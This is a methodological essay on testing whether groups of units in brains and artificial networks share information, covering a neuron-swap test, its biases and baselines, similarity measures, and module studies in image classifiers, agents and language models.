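To calculate the size of the effect for random groups, suppose every unit's tuning is an independent draw from a population with mean m and variance v. A shuffle leaves one unit in place on average. A unit that stays in place keeps its own weight and contributes m² + v to the average signal, while a unit that moves contributes m². The average signal is therefore nm² + v within modules and nm² across modules, where no unit can stay in place. The within-module swap has an advantage of v even though the units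 in a module have nothing in common.

If the population's average tuning is zero, the signal without a swap averages nv, so the advantage is 1/n of that signal.

| Units in the module | Advantage as a share of the unswapped signal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 8 | 12.5% |
| 34 | 2.9% |

With two units, half of all shuffles change nothing, so a decoder with 70 per cent accuracy would average about 60 per cent after the "swap", even if the two units were unrelated. With eight units whose tunings vary as much as those in the example with reversed signs, the bias is about 5 percentage points.

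Many modules in the temporal lobe data were small enough for this bias to matter. Chapeton and colleagues write that the weights were paired with "a different neuron from the same module". This is true of every weight only if they excluded shuffles that leave a neuron in place, and they do not say in the main text that they did.

One remedy is to use only permutations that move every unit. About 37 per cent of random shuffles of eight units do so, and a program can redraw until it finds one. The average signal within the module then falls from nā² to nā² minus the variance of the tunings in A (with n − 1 in the denominator). For random groups, this removes the advantage exactly. Han shows that when a fixed set is randomly ordered, any two different members have the same slight negative correlation. Assigning units to groups at random is equivalent to ordering them randomly, so two different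 units are on average no more alike inside a group than across groups.

If every unit has to move, a module of two units allows only one permutation and a module of three allows only two. Repeating the swap 100 times then adds nothing, so it is better to leave out modules this small. Accuracy also drops below guessing in small modules with balanced signs. In the example with reversed signs, it falls to about 44 per cent, because a unit that can no longer be paired with its own weight is slightly more likely to be paired with one of the opposite sign.

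This remedy doesn't help either if researchers test only modules whose decoders beat chance, because that selection brings the advantage back. Suppose the randomly scattered face neurons now average two per group of eight, but the group researchers pick happens to have four. After a permutation that moves every unit, an average of 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, face neurons land on a useful weight. With activity from an average group, the figure is 4 × 2/8, or 1.

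### The random-partition baseline

The random-partition baseline accounts for these effects together, so they don't have to be calculated separately. It comes from running the test on about a thousand random partitions with the same group sizes, training new decoders each time. The results show what differences to expect when the grouping contains no information about the units.

Suppose swaps within the real modules leave accuracy 6 percentage points higher than swaps across them, and the average difference for random partitions is 5 points. Then only 1 point is due to the real partition. If 12 out of 999 random partitions produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013.

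*Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall* reports a related control, which tested whether dividing neurons into two groups helped to decode which of four conditions an animal was in. The researchers pooled the neurons, shuffled them between the groups and decoded again. The conditions became harder to separate, which indicated that the division itself carried information, although some information remained in the pooled activity. The baseline for the swap test has to measure what the grouping adds to the difference between two swaps rather than to decoding.

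The random partitions must go through every step that the real one did. If the researchers discarded real modules whose decoders performed at chance, they must discard random groups by the same rule. The random groups should also match the real modules in anything else that could make their units alike. If each real module lies within a single layer of an artificial network, for example, each random group should too. Otherwise the real modules may outperform the random groups only because units in the same layer resemble one another.

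Comparing against the baseline cannot fix the sign problem, because a module with balanced signs will look no better than a random group, however closely its units are related.

### Equal numbers and equal scales

A difference in module size puts the across-module swap at a disadvantage, but not the within-module swap. Randomly sampling units from a larger module does not bias the average signal, but reusing units from a smaller module increases the noise.

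Suppose B has only two units, with tunings of 1 and 0.5. Its average tuning is 0.75, the same as A's. But each of B's units has to replace four of A's, so a random error in one unit affects four weights. If the total weight is split evenly between the two units, the noise rises from 4.5 to 8.5 and accuracy falls to 70 per cent. A within-module swap gives 84 per cent, and the 14-point difference comes from reusing B's units rather than from tuning.

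Researchers can make the comparison fair by drawing the same number of units, n, from each module, running the test, and repeating it with new draws. If each module has at least 2n units, a simpler alternative to shuffling units within a module is to train the decoder on n of them and then feed it n others. No unit can then stay in place, and the within-module and between-module swaps differ only in where the new units come from. A recording of eight neurons per module rarely allows this, but artificial networks often have more than enough units.

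Units also differ in their average activity. If B's units are more active than A's for both categories, A's decoder receives a sum that is too high and labels too many trials "person". In the worked example, a module with the same tuning as A but a mean activity 1 higher per unit would reduce accuracy from 84 to 68 per cent. To prevent this, researchers should rescale each unit using its own mean and standard deviation from the training trials, and keep using those values when the unit is swapped. Chapeton and colleagues rescaled each neuron's activity against its own baseline period, but during the swaps they appear to have applied the original module's scaling parameters to the new neurons.

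### Results that count as independent

The ordered pairs of modules in one network are not independent, so it is safer to reduce each network or recording session to a single number, such as the real difference minus the average difference across its random partitions, and run the statistical test on those numbers. Sessions from the same patient should also be grouped unless there is good reason to treat them as separate.

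The random partitions show whether the modules in one network are better than chance, while the test over networks shows whether the result is likely to hold for another network trained in the same way. A two-sided sign test needs at least six networks to reach p < 0.05. If all six give a positive number, p is 2/64, or 0.03, while five out of five gives 0.06.

This takes little computation for small artificial networks. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 networks to recognise handwritten digits, nine for each of 30 training settings, and discarded 21 that performed poorly. They also analysed 500 untrained networks for comparison, and found that much of the agreement between certain ways of defining modules was already there before training. An untrained comparison is useful for the swap test too, because units with random weights can still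 respond differently to people and places if the pictures differ.

### Measures that ignore sign

Where signs have no meaning, researchers can compare units without swapping them. The simplest way is to take the absolute correlation between two units' tuning, then compare the average for pairs within modules with the average for pairs across modules. Lange and colleagues used a version of this measure to find modules. They took the absolute covariance of two units' activity over all inputs, and in some analyses divided it by the units' variability to get an absolute correlation.

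In the simple model, the covariance of two units is the product of their tunings. For the module with balanced signs, the average absolute covariance within the module is 0.55, the same as before the reversal. For a module whose units all have a tuning of 0.1, it is 0.075. This measure therefore detects the similarity that the swaps missed.

Without signs, however, chance correlations no longer cancel out. With only two categories, any two tuned units have an absolute correlation of exactly 1. With four categories, the absolute correlation averages 0.5 between unrelated units whose average responses follow a normal distribution. Correlating the responses to 240 individual images reduces this to about 0.05, but the result then also reflects similarities unrelated to category, such as a shared response to bright pictures. This comparison also needs the random-partition baseline.

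This measure compares units in pairs, so it also misses relationships among three or more units. Lange and colleagues note that units can be independent in pairs but dependent as a group. For example, if two units switch on and off independently and a third is active only when exactly one of them is, no two of the three are correlated, yet any two determine the third.

Another approach compares the distances between categories. For each group of units, researchers measure the distance between the average responses to each pair of categories (people, places, animals and objects), which gives a matrix of six distances. They can then split a module into halves and check whether the matrices of the two halves resemble each other more than matrices from different modules do. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that such a matrix stays the same if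 the units are reordered or the whole pattern of responses is rotated. Reversing the sign of a unit also leaves the distances unchanged.

The same property means that this approach cannot detect differences in what individual units do. For example, one unit in module X might be active for people and animals and suppressed for places and objects, while another is active for people and places and suppressed for animals and objects. In module Y, one unit might separate only people from objects, and the other only animals from places. With suitable response strengths, the four categories form a square of the same size in both modules, so all six distances between categories match. But no unit in Y has the tuning of any unit in X, so two modules can have matching distances without having units that look alike under a swap.

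Measures of this kind are also sensitive to the number of units. Lange and colleagues tried to define modules by how differently groups of units represented the inputs, but found no obvious way to keep the measure from favouring large or small groups. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares how similar pairs of stimuli are in one group's activity with how similar they are in the other's. It is 1 for perfect alignment and 0 when the groups have nothing in common. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual estimate of CKA is heavily biased when researchers have only a sample of the neurons and stimuli, and provides a correction.

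This bias can be mistaken for a real result. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), uncorrected CKA between brain recordings and two image-recognition networks rose from layer to layer, and it rose in the same way after the researchers shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the images. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) lists similar distortions in other measures. A comparison of modules should therefore use groups of equal size, a corrected estimate and a control with shuffled stimuli.

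*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) presents a way to compare groups of different sizes while still accounting for the tuning of individual units. The method matches each unit in one group with the units most like it in the other. A unit can divide its share among several partners, but every unit must end up with the same total share as the others in its group. Without this condition, every unit could choose its best partner, and a large group would seem similar to everything because it would contain a good match for almost any unit. Khosla and Williams give an example of two groups that have no correlation with each other but each match a third, larger group perfectly.

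In a module with four units for faces and four for places, a random swap will often replace a place unit with a face unit. Matching instead pairs units of the same kind, so two halves with the same mixture will come out as similar. Matching is sensitive to sign, but researchers could avoid this by using absolute correlations. It would still miss similarity found only in the combined activity of a group, as with modules X and Y. Because matching searches for the best partners, it will also make unrelated units appear somewhat similar, particularly in large groups.

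Information theory offers measures that do not depend on the form of the tuning. Kriegeskorte and Wei define mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about a stimulus from knowing the response. With two equally common categories, it is at most 1 bit. Redundancy is the sum of the information the units convey separately minus the information they convey together. If two units each identify the category without error, they convey 1 bit each and 1 bit together, so their redundancy is 1 bit, even if one unit's responses are reversed.

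*High Stimulus-Related Information in Barrel Cortex Inhibitory Interneurons* reports such a comparison between groups of inhibitory and excitatory neurons, selected to convey the same total information about the frequency of a stimulus (1.69 bits). Redundancy was 0.51 bits in the inhibitory group and 0.79 bits in the excitatory group. Matching the totals was sensible because groups that convey more information also have more of it to share.

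Redundancy can nevertheless be small in units with identical tuning. In the simple model, two units with a tuning of 1 and σ = 2 convey about 0.16 bits each and 0.29 bits together, so their redundancy is only 0.03 bits. Each unit is so noisy that a second one adds mostly new information, and a module of such units would seem to share very little. Redundancy can also be negative. If the category is the state of the third on-off unit in the earlier example, the other two units convey nothing separately and 1 bit together, so their redundancy is −1 bit. In a larger module, negative contributions like this can cancel real overlap between other units and leave a total near zero.

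## Dividing an artificial network without building in the answer

Chapeton and colleagues kept their partition separate from their test by using two signals, field potentials and spikes. An artificial unit has only one activity value for each input, so researchers have to keep the partition and the test independent in some other way. They can link units by their weights, by how their activity varies together, or by their effects on the output, and this choice changes what a positive swap test means.

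### Links from weights

The most direct choice is to use the network's own wiring, with the absolute value of the trained weight between two units as the strength of their link. Units in the same layer usually have no direct connection, so they share a module only if they connect to the same units in neighbouring layers.

This graph contains no activity, so the test images cannot influence the partition. If units in the same weight module carried similar category information, wiring would predict which units carry similar information. However, the swaps should stay within one layer, because a unit that gets most of its input from one unit in the layer below will respond like that unit just from receiving its signal. Using absolute weights causes another problem, because a unit that strongly inhibits another will tend to join its module even though the two have opposite tuning.

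The connection strengths are also partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same, but changes the strength of every connection the unit has. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different weight partitions.

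Filan, Casper and colleagues published an early study of weight modules, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, in 2020 and replaced it in 2021 with *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units, pruned away 90 per cent of the weights, and divided the units into four modules with little connection weight between them. They then shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and divided the shuffled networks in the same way. They trained ten networks for each condition, with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training.

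| Training images | Networks more modular than all 320 shuffles, no dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 60,000 random images, not learned | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 random images | 10 of 10 (memorised) | 3 of 10 (not memorised) |

The differences were often significant but small. In the clothing networks without dropout, about 47 per cent of the link weight attached to a module's units led out of the module, compared with 50 per cent after shuffling.

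The random images are the most useful for the question of meaning because their pixels and labels were random, so their classes had no content that units could share. Yet the networks that memorised them had modules as well separated as those of the clothing networks, with the same figure of 47 per cent. Weight modules can therefore form when a network learns, even if there are no real categories to learn.

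A division can also exist without being visible in the weights. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) designed a task with four binary inputs and four outputs. Two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two only on the remaining inputs. They trained nine networks to perform the task perfectly, then measured the total strength of the paths from each input to each output. In the three networks with one hidden layer, paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than paths between related ones. In the six deeper networks, the tests did not establish this difference for both halves of the task. Presumably, strong paths can cancel one another, so an output may not depend on an input even when strong paths connect them. After the researchers pruned the networks, the division became visible in the weights.

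Modules may overlap in function even when they are obvious in the wiring, as in the two-digit networks of Béna and Goodman. In later experiments with modules of 25 recurrent neurons, they measured specialisation by training a new classifier to read each digit from one module, silencing a module to see which digit became harder to identify, and checking whether a module's state stayed similar when one digit stayed the same. They found only weak specialisation on all three measures at Q values above 0.4.

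Their formula for this network helps to explain why. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, then

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

When Q is 0.4, p is 11 per cent, so about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction are present, although the task requires each module to send only one bit. Q reaches 0.49 when about six connections remain. Specialisation also depended on the inputs, which Q does not measure. It was lower when the two digits tended to be the same, and considerably lower when both modules received both digits.

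The modules' specialisation even changed while the network was running. Modules with many connections between them lost much of it as soon as they began to communicate. The same partition could therefore pass a swap test at one time step and fail it at the next, so researchers testing a recurrent network should choose the time step in advance.

### Links from activity

Researchers can also show the network many inputs, record every unit's activity, and use the correlation between two units' activities as the strength of their link. If units in the same module then carry similar category information, this means that units whose activities correlate on one set of inputs also carry similar information about the categories in another set. That result is informative only if the two sets differ in the right way.

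How the method treats negative correlations can determine the test's result in advance. If it uses absolute correlations, a unit that responds to faces and a unit that falls silent for faces will join the same module. The module then has balanced signs, and the within-module swap will do great damage. If the method separates negatively correlated units, the two will be in different modules and the test is likely to succeed.

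Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, used signed correlations. They trained a network to decide which of two noisy signals had the higher average, then applied the Louvain algorithm to its activity during the task, which produced four modules. The average activity of one module correlated at 0.78 with the accumulated difference between the signals, and that of another at −0.86. In 100 more networks, the average correlations were 0.73 and −0.74.

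These modules clearly carry information about the task, but the method made this result very likely. The accumulated difference is the main variable in the task. Units that rise with it correlate positively with one another and negatively with units that fall with it, and the version of Q the researchers used tends to put the two kinds in separate modules.

The researchers then removed the connections from one module to the output units. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on trials where the correct answer was the first signal, and did not change on the others. Removing the other module's connections had the opposite effect. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the partition did not guarantee that the output would depend on each module in this way.

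Correlation modules can also appear in an untrained network. Tanner and colleagues connected two input units to 100 output units with random weights and fed in random numbers. The output units still divided into modules, which followed the signs of their two incoming weights. They took this as evidence that the module boundaries reflect the network's connections. But random weights vary continuously, so two units on either side of a boundary can be almost identical. This is another reason to include untrained networks in the comparison.

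A partition based on activity also depends on the inputs. When the researchers trained one network on two tasks, they could tell which task it was performing from how its units divided into modules. Such a partition therefore describes a network together with a particular set of inputs.

### Links from effects on the output

Researchers can also link units that have similar effects on the network's outputs. They calculate how much each output would change if a unit's activity rose slightly, which gives each unit a list of effects, one for each output. Two units have a strong link if their lists are similar. A positive result on the swap test would show that units with similar effects also respond to similar categories.

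If a unit in the last hidden layer of an image classifier responds to dogs, training will usually give it a positive weight to the "dog" output. The unit's effect on the output therefore already reflects what it responds to, so grouping units into modules by these effects can build in much of the shared semantic information being tested for.

Lange and colleagues compared partitions based on inputs with partitions based on outputs. They used four measures of similarity between two units:

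- how strongly their activities varied together over the images
- how similarly they reacted to small changes in the pixels
- how similarly they affected the outputs
- how much the effect of one unit on the network's error depended on the activity of the other.

They calculated each measure with and without correcting for differences in the units' overall scale, which gave eight partitions of each hidden layer. Each layer had 64 units, and the search for the highest Q rarely divided them into more than six modules.

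The partitions based on the two input measures generally agreed with each other, as did those based on the two output measures. But the input-based partitions agreed little with the output-based ones, although the researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results. The output-based partitions already agreed with each other before training, while the input-based ones came to agree only with training. Training also slightly reduced the gap between the two groups.

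Such a gap could arise in a network that classifies handwritten digits. One unit might respond to a loop at the top, as in 8 and 9, and another to a loop at the bottom, as in 6 and 8. They respond to different images, but both can raise the score for 8. Two units that both respond to the top loop could have different effects, one raising the score for 9 and the other lowering the score for 4. A partition based on inputs would group these two units together despite their different effects.

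The swap test compares what units respond to, so it favours modules based on inputs. Units in modules based on outputs may still work together even if those modules fail the test. The study used only small networks and handwritten digits, and the researchers note that this task may not have a meaningful modular solution. Even so, the study is a good reason to run the test on more than one kind of partition.

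Lange and colleagues expected dropout to spread functions over many units and so lower Q, but it raised Q more than any other setting they tried. The number of modules hardly changed, but the units within each module became near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy can stand in for a unit that dropout switches off. Swapping near-copies hardly changes a decoder's performance, so a network trained with dropout may pass the test because its units are redundant, even if it has no interesting organisation.

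### How a partition builds in the answer

Suppose a network has 1,000 units that respond to images at random. We show it 100 images, 25 from each of four categories, and assign each unit to the category for which its average response is highest. This gives four modules of about 250 units each.

In a typical unit, chance puts the highest of the four averages about 0.21 standard deviations above zero and the other three about 0.07 below. This difference is small compared with the noise in one unit's responses, but averaging over 250 units reduces that noise to about 0.06 standard deviations. If we guess each image's category from the module with the highest average response, we will be right more than 99 per cent of the time on the original 100 images but only 25 per cent of the time on new images, the rate expected by chance.

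New images expose this error because the apparent tuning was only noise, but they do not help when a partition sorts units by their real tuning. In the simple model of people and places, with noise of σ = 2, two units with a tuning of 1 have a correlation of 0.2 over a mixed set of images. If one has a tuning of −1 instead, the correlation is −0.2. With enough images, a signed partition will put the units that prefer people in one module and those that prefer places in another. The units will keep these preferences on new images, so the swap test will succeed, but only because the partition had already grouped them by preference.

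This problem depends on whether the tested categories vary across the images used for the partition. Leaving out the labels does not solve it, because the correlations never used them, and an unlabelled collection of holiday photographs still contains people and places.

The safest remedy is to divide the network using either its responses to images that contain none of the tested categories or its weights. If neither is practical, researchers can take a separate set of labelled photographs and subtract each unit's average response to each category before calculating the correlations. In the simple model this reduces every correlation to zero, because the category was all the units had in common. In a real network, other shared variation remains and can be used to divide the units.

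Subtracting the units' averages does not remove all their shared variation, because a person who fills the frame will probably excite all the person units more than a distant figure does. Images without people avoid this problem, but they may fail to activate modules that only photographs of people would reveal, so a negative result with such images is hard to interpret.

### Modules in agents and language models

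More recent studies have applied these methods to networks that act or produce text, and provide several kinds of evidence about what modules do. Some of this evidence doesn't depend on how the researchers found the modules.

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) studied small agents that learned by trial and error to reach a target in a grid. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 32 units. The researchers gave every unit a position and penalised long connections during training, which encouraged modules to form. They also moved units from time to time to shorten their strongest connections.

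They partitioned the weights with the Louvain algorithm, which tended to split modules that ran through several layers. They then merged neighbouring modules whenever this raised a score, the sum of how isolated the modules were and how well they matched a partition based on activity correlations. Merging raised average isolation by 16.8 per cent and the match with the activity-based partition by 33.7 per cent. But they accepted only merges that raised this score, so the improvement is not independent evidence that the modules have distinct functions.

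The researchers therefore changed the modules and watched what the agents did. When they replaced all the parameters of one module with −50, forward and backward moves fell by 83 per cent. In a network for another task, the same change to one module reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. With a weaker penalty on long connections, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent.

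Some of this suppression is expected, because the partition also covers the output units that select the moves. More informatively, the proportion of moves that ended in failure did not rise in the tasks with moving obstacles, so the remaining module could apparently still make good decisions. These results show that the modules control different directions of movement, but the experiment did not compare the information carried by units within a module. Because the training encouraged modules, the results also do not show that ordinary networks have them. At the point where modules emerged, the extra constraint had reduced the agents' average success by 0.8 to 12.5 per cent, depending on the task.

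*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which named one of its modules "Algorithmic Programming", partitioned neurons and text samples together. The algorithm pairs each group of neurons with a group of samples. It moves one neuron at a time to the group that most improves a score, then does the same for the samples, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. The score rewards high activity within the pairs and penalises very small groups.

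For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the algorithm matched groups of neurons with groups of samples in ten pairs, arranged so that activity would be high within each pair. A chart of the results showed high activity within the pairs and low activity elsewhere. The researchers call this clear visual evidence of separate functions, but the pattern was largely built in by the algorithm.

A second check used categories that the partition had not used, such as coding, mathematics and translation. The researchers averaged the activity of each module and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict a sample's category from the averages. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was 75.4 per cent accurate on unseen samples, compared with 73.4 per cent for the best of five standard clustering methods. With twenty modules, the figures were 81.8 and 79.9 per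 cent. The seven categories were roughly equal in size, so guessing would be about 14 per cent accurate.

The module averages clearly contain category information. However, the main article does not say whether the researchers also excluded the test samples from the data used to divide the network. They did not compare their modules with random groups of neurons, whose averages could also predict the category better than chance. A random group's average still summarizes the network's activity, and a classifier given ten of these averages may find small but consistent differences between categories.

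A more basic limitation is that a module's average can predict the category even if only a few of its neurons carry the information. The algorithm also used the absolute value of each neuron's activity. It can therefore group a neuron that becomes strongly positive for code with one that becomes strongly negative, even though a decoder with fixed weights could not substitute one for the other.

Researchers have also replaced neurons with learned features, which are meant to have clearer individual meanings. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin, 2026) analysed two Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, using transcoders. A transcoder imitates part of a layer's computation with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* provides transcoders for every layer of these models. Deng and Jin extracted 16,384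 features per layer and linked those that were active together across a million tokens (words or parts of words) of educational web text.

The resulting networks had dense communities and a few highly connected hubs, with values similar to those for networks in the cortex. As evidence of shared meaning, Deng and Jin report that the communities and hubs are interpretable and form a hierarchy that runs from tokenisation through syntax and semantics to morphology, the structure of words. This makes the communities easier to describe, but features that are active on the same tokens will seem to be about the same thing. A stronger test would be to check whether the features in each community found in this text also carry the same information about categories in a different kind of text.

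Deng, Hu and colleagues took a similar approach further in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They grouped features that were active together on a handful of prompts, then removed or amplified the groups associated with particular countries, words or relations, such as "capital city". The model's answers changed predictably, which is evidence that it used the groups.

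The method worked less well when Deng and colleagues applied it to transcoders in a translation task. For some prompts, they could remove essentially all the most active features without changing the model's output. They attribute this at least partly to information in the transcoder's error, the part of the layer's output that its features do not reproduce. A partition of transcoder features can therefore leave out information the model uses.

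### A design for an image classifier

None of these results comes from running the swap test itself on artificial units. Researchers could apply it to an image classifier by taking a layer with 512 channels and averaging each channel's activations over the image, which gives one number per channel for each image.

1. Show the network 20,000 close-ups of bark, sand and water, along with computer-generated patterns. None should contain people, places, animals or man-made objects, the four categories in the test. Set aside channels that hardly respond.
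2. Calculate the signed correlations between the remaining channels and run the Louvain algorithm many times. Choose the partition that agrees best with the others, and fix it before using any labelled photographs.
3. Take 2,000 new photographs, 500 from each category, with similar brightness and contrast. Use half to train the decoders and half to test them.
4. Draw 20 channels from a module and train a decoder on them. Feed it 20 other channels from the same module, then 20 from a different one, and compare the accuracies. Leave out modules with fewer than 40 channels.
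5. Repeat the fourth step with 1,000 random partitions of the same channels into groups of the same sizes.
6. Repeat the whole procedure on at least six networks trained from different random starting weights, and count each network as one result.

Two further runs would make the result easier to interpret. The first would deliberately make the test circular by dividing the channels according to their responses to the labelled photographs. The second would apply the original design to untrained networks.

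Suppose the circular partition exceeds its random baseline by 12 percentage points, the partition from bark and patterns exceeds its own by 4, and the untrained networks reach 3. Making the partition independent of the tested categories would then remove 8 of the 12 points. Three of the remaining 4 points could arise without training, because channels with random weights can be sensitive to the same fine detail in both bark and animal fur.

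Training could also produce channels that respond alike for purely visual reasons. Channels that detect curves will vary together on the patterns and may all respond more to animals than to buildings. To check for this, researchers could train the decoders on photographs and test them on line drawings, much as Haxby and colleagues did with brain scans. Line drawings have little texture, so any advantage that remains on them is unlikely to come from fur or brickwork. But they keep the outlines, so curves could still explain the advantage unless the researchers also matched the categories for shape.

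## Features of artificial units that distort the comparison

Chapeton and colleagues designed the swap test for neurons, which are separate cells. An artificial unit is one number in a long list, and its sign, scale and even identity can be arbitrary results of training. Some of these differences hide real modules, and others make meaningless groups look like modules.

### Units that respond to several things

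A unit has mixed selectivity when it responds to several unrelated features or tasks. Interpretability researchers usually call such a unit polysemantic. This mixing can invalidate the swap test.

Suppose a layer has eight units. Four have a tuning of 1 for people versus places and don't distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes. The other four have a tuning of 1 for indoors versus outdoors and don't distinguish people from places. If each group of four is a module, a decoder trained on the first to recognise people will fail on the second. We can then pair each unit from the first group with one from the second and replace the pair with its sum and its difference, both divided by √2. This rotation loses no information, and adjusting the next layer's weights can undo it.

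After the rotation, all eight units have a tuning of about 0.71 for people. Every possible module now has the same average tuning, so swaps across modules do no more damage than swaps within them. The test therefore gives a false negative, because the two kinds of information are as separable as before. In the data, the decoders would work well, but the difference in damage between across-module and within-module swaps would be no larger than in random partitions.

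Training can easily produce such mixing. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that keep several running totals at once. Every unit carried information about all the totals when the input and output connections reached every unit, but the network split into separate populations when each total had its own input and output units. The activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output, also matters, but no common choice prevents mixing. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) reports that even ReLU networks contain units active in several contexts.

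A rotation can reverse the mixing in the example because there are only as many features as units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish this case from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two units. Red produces the activities (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer can detect red by reading the first unit and setting negative values to zero, and it can detect green and blue the same way along their own directions. But no rotation can give each colour its own unit, because there are three colours and only two units.

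Superposition also creates a problem for the linear decoder in the swap test. Suppose one unit's activity is the value of one feature minus the value of another, and both features are usually zero. Shi and colleagues show that a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A decoder that can set negative values to zero recovers almost all of the variance if the features are rare enough. Researchers who discard modules because a linear decoder performs poorly could therefore discard modules that contain the information.

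Finding polysemantic units does not by itself show which kind of mixing is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such units are widespread but can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

### Modules that appear after a rotation

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla tested whether networks with mixed units still have separable functions. They trained recurrent networks of 256 units on eleven tasks and focused on two that share no computation. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks had tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Others had softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive.

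The researchers looked for a way to divide the activity into a part that served the first task, a part that served the second, and a remainder. At the strictest level, each part had to consist of whole units. At the next level, they could first rotate the activity, which preserves all lengths and angles. At the loosest level, they could also stretch and shear it, within a limit on how uneven the stretching could be.

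They then set one part to zero at every time step while the network performed both tasks. Their measure of separation is the double dissociation index,

DDI = min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), or zero if this is negative,

where S₁ and S₂ are the falls in accuracy on each task when its own part is missing, and C₁ and C₂ are the falls when the other task's part is missing. A high score requires both removals to do serious damage to their own task and little to the other.

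| How the activity is divided | DDI, softplus units | DDI, tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units, chosen by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for suitable sets of whole units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. By the researchers' criterion, 74 per cent of softplus units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent of tanh units. The tanh networks' modular organisation for these tasks appears after a rotation, but someone who looked only at single units would conclude that they had none.

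Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. These networks were about 87 per cent accurate on both tasks. Removing the motion part left accuracy at 51 per cent for motion and 84 per cent for colour. Removing the colour part left it at 85 per cent for motion and 56 per cent for colour. From the unrounded averages, the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy here, so the highest index one could expect is about 0.37. Only the general linear map separated the tasks in these networks; a rotation was not enough.

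Such a flexible method might create a separation that the network does not have. On the same ten networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also found little or no separation between tasks that share most of their computation. For one such pair, comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, the best result over all settings was 0.05 for softplus units and zero for tanh units. These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the result. The steady rise from one level to the next is less informative, because the search at each looser level started from the solution at a stricter one.

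They found a similar pattern in Swin-Base, an image model, using 100 scenes, each redrawn in 100 artistic styles. For each image, they counted how many of its 99 nearest neighbours shared its style, first in the part of the activity meant for style and then in the part meant for content. A ratio of 1 between the two counts means no separation. The ratio was 1.1 when the parts consisted of whole units, 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a general linear map. With shuffled labels, the ratios stayed near 1. The ResNets, a family of image models, showed little separation even with the general map.

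In the language model GPT-2 XL, the equivalent score for separating grammar from meaning was 0 for whole units and 0.95 for the general map, out of a maximum of 1. The researchers did not ablate any part of the image and language models, so those results show that the information is separable. The evidence that separate parts of the activity support separate tasks comes only from the recurrent networks.

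These experiments show that a negative result on single units is weak evidence that a network lacks separate functions. None of them used the swap test, so they do not establish how it would have scored the same networks.

### Directions and learned features in place of units

Researchers could rotate the activity before running the test and swap directions instead of units. Whether they should depends on how arbitrary the units are. Khosla and Williams gradually rotated the axes of image networks and measured how well the axes matched those of other networks. The original axes matched better than chance, even between networks with different architectures or training images, which suggests that individual units in these networks are meaningful.

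*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and are linearly similar in adjacent layers, their individual units must also match. Large networks usually have many spare units, though, so they may not be minimal enough for this result to apply. For language models, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) concludes that the original axes match less well than the best rotation of them. Researchers could use *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) to check whether a network's activity clusters around its unit axes before choosing what to swap.

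Using directions can also make the test circular. Saha and colleagues found their maps using the correct answers to each task, or pairs of images that shared a scene or a style. That suits their question, but if researchers chose directions for their category information, a swap test on those directions would be circular in the same way as a test on a partition based on tuning. They would have to choose the directions without using the tested categories, or at least repeat the whole fitting procedure with shuffled labels.

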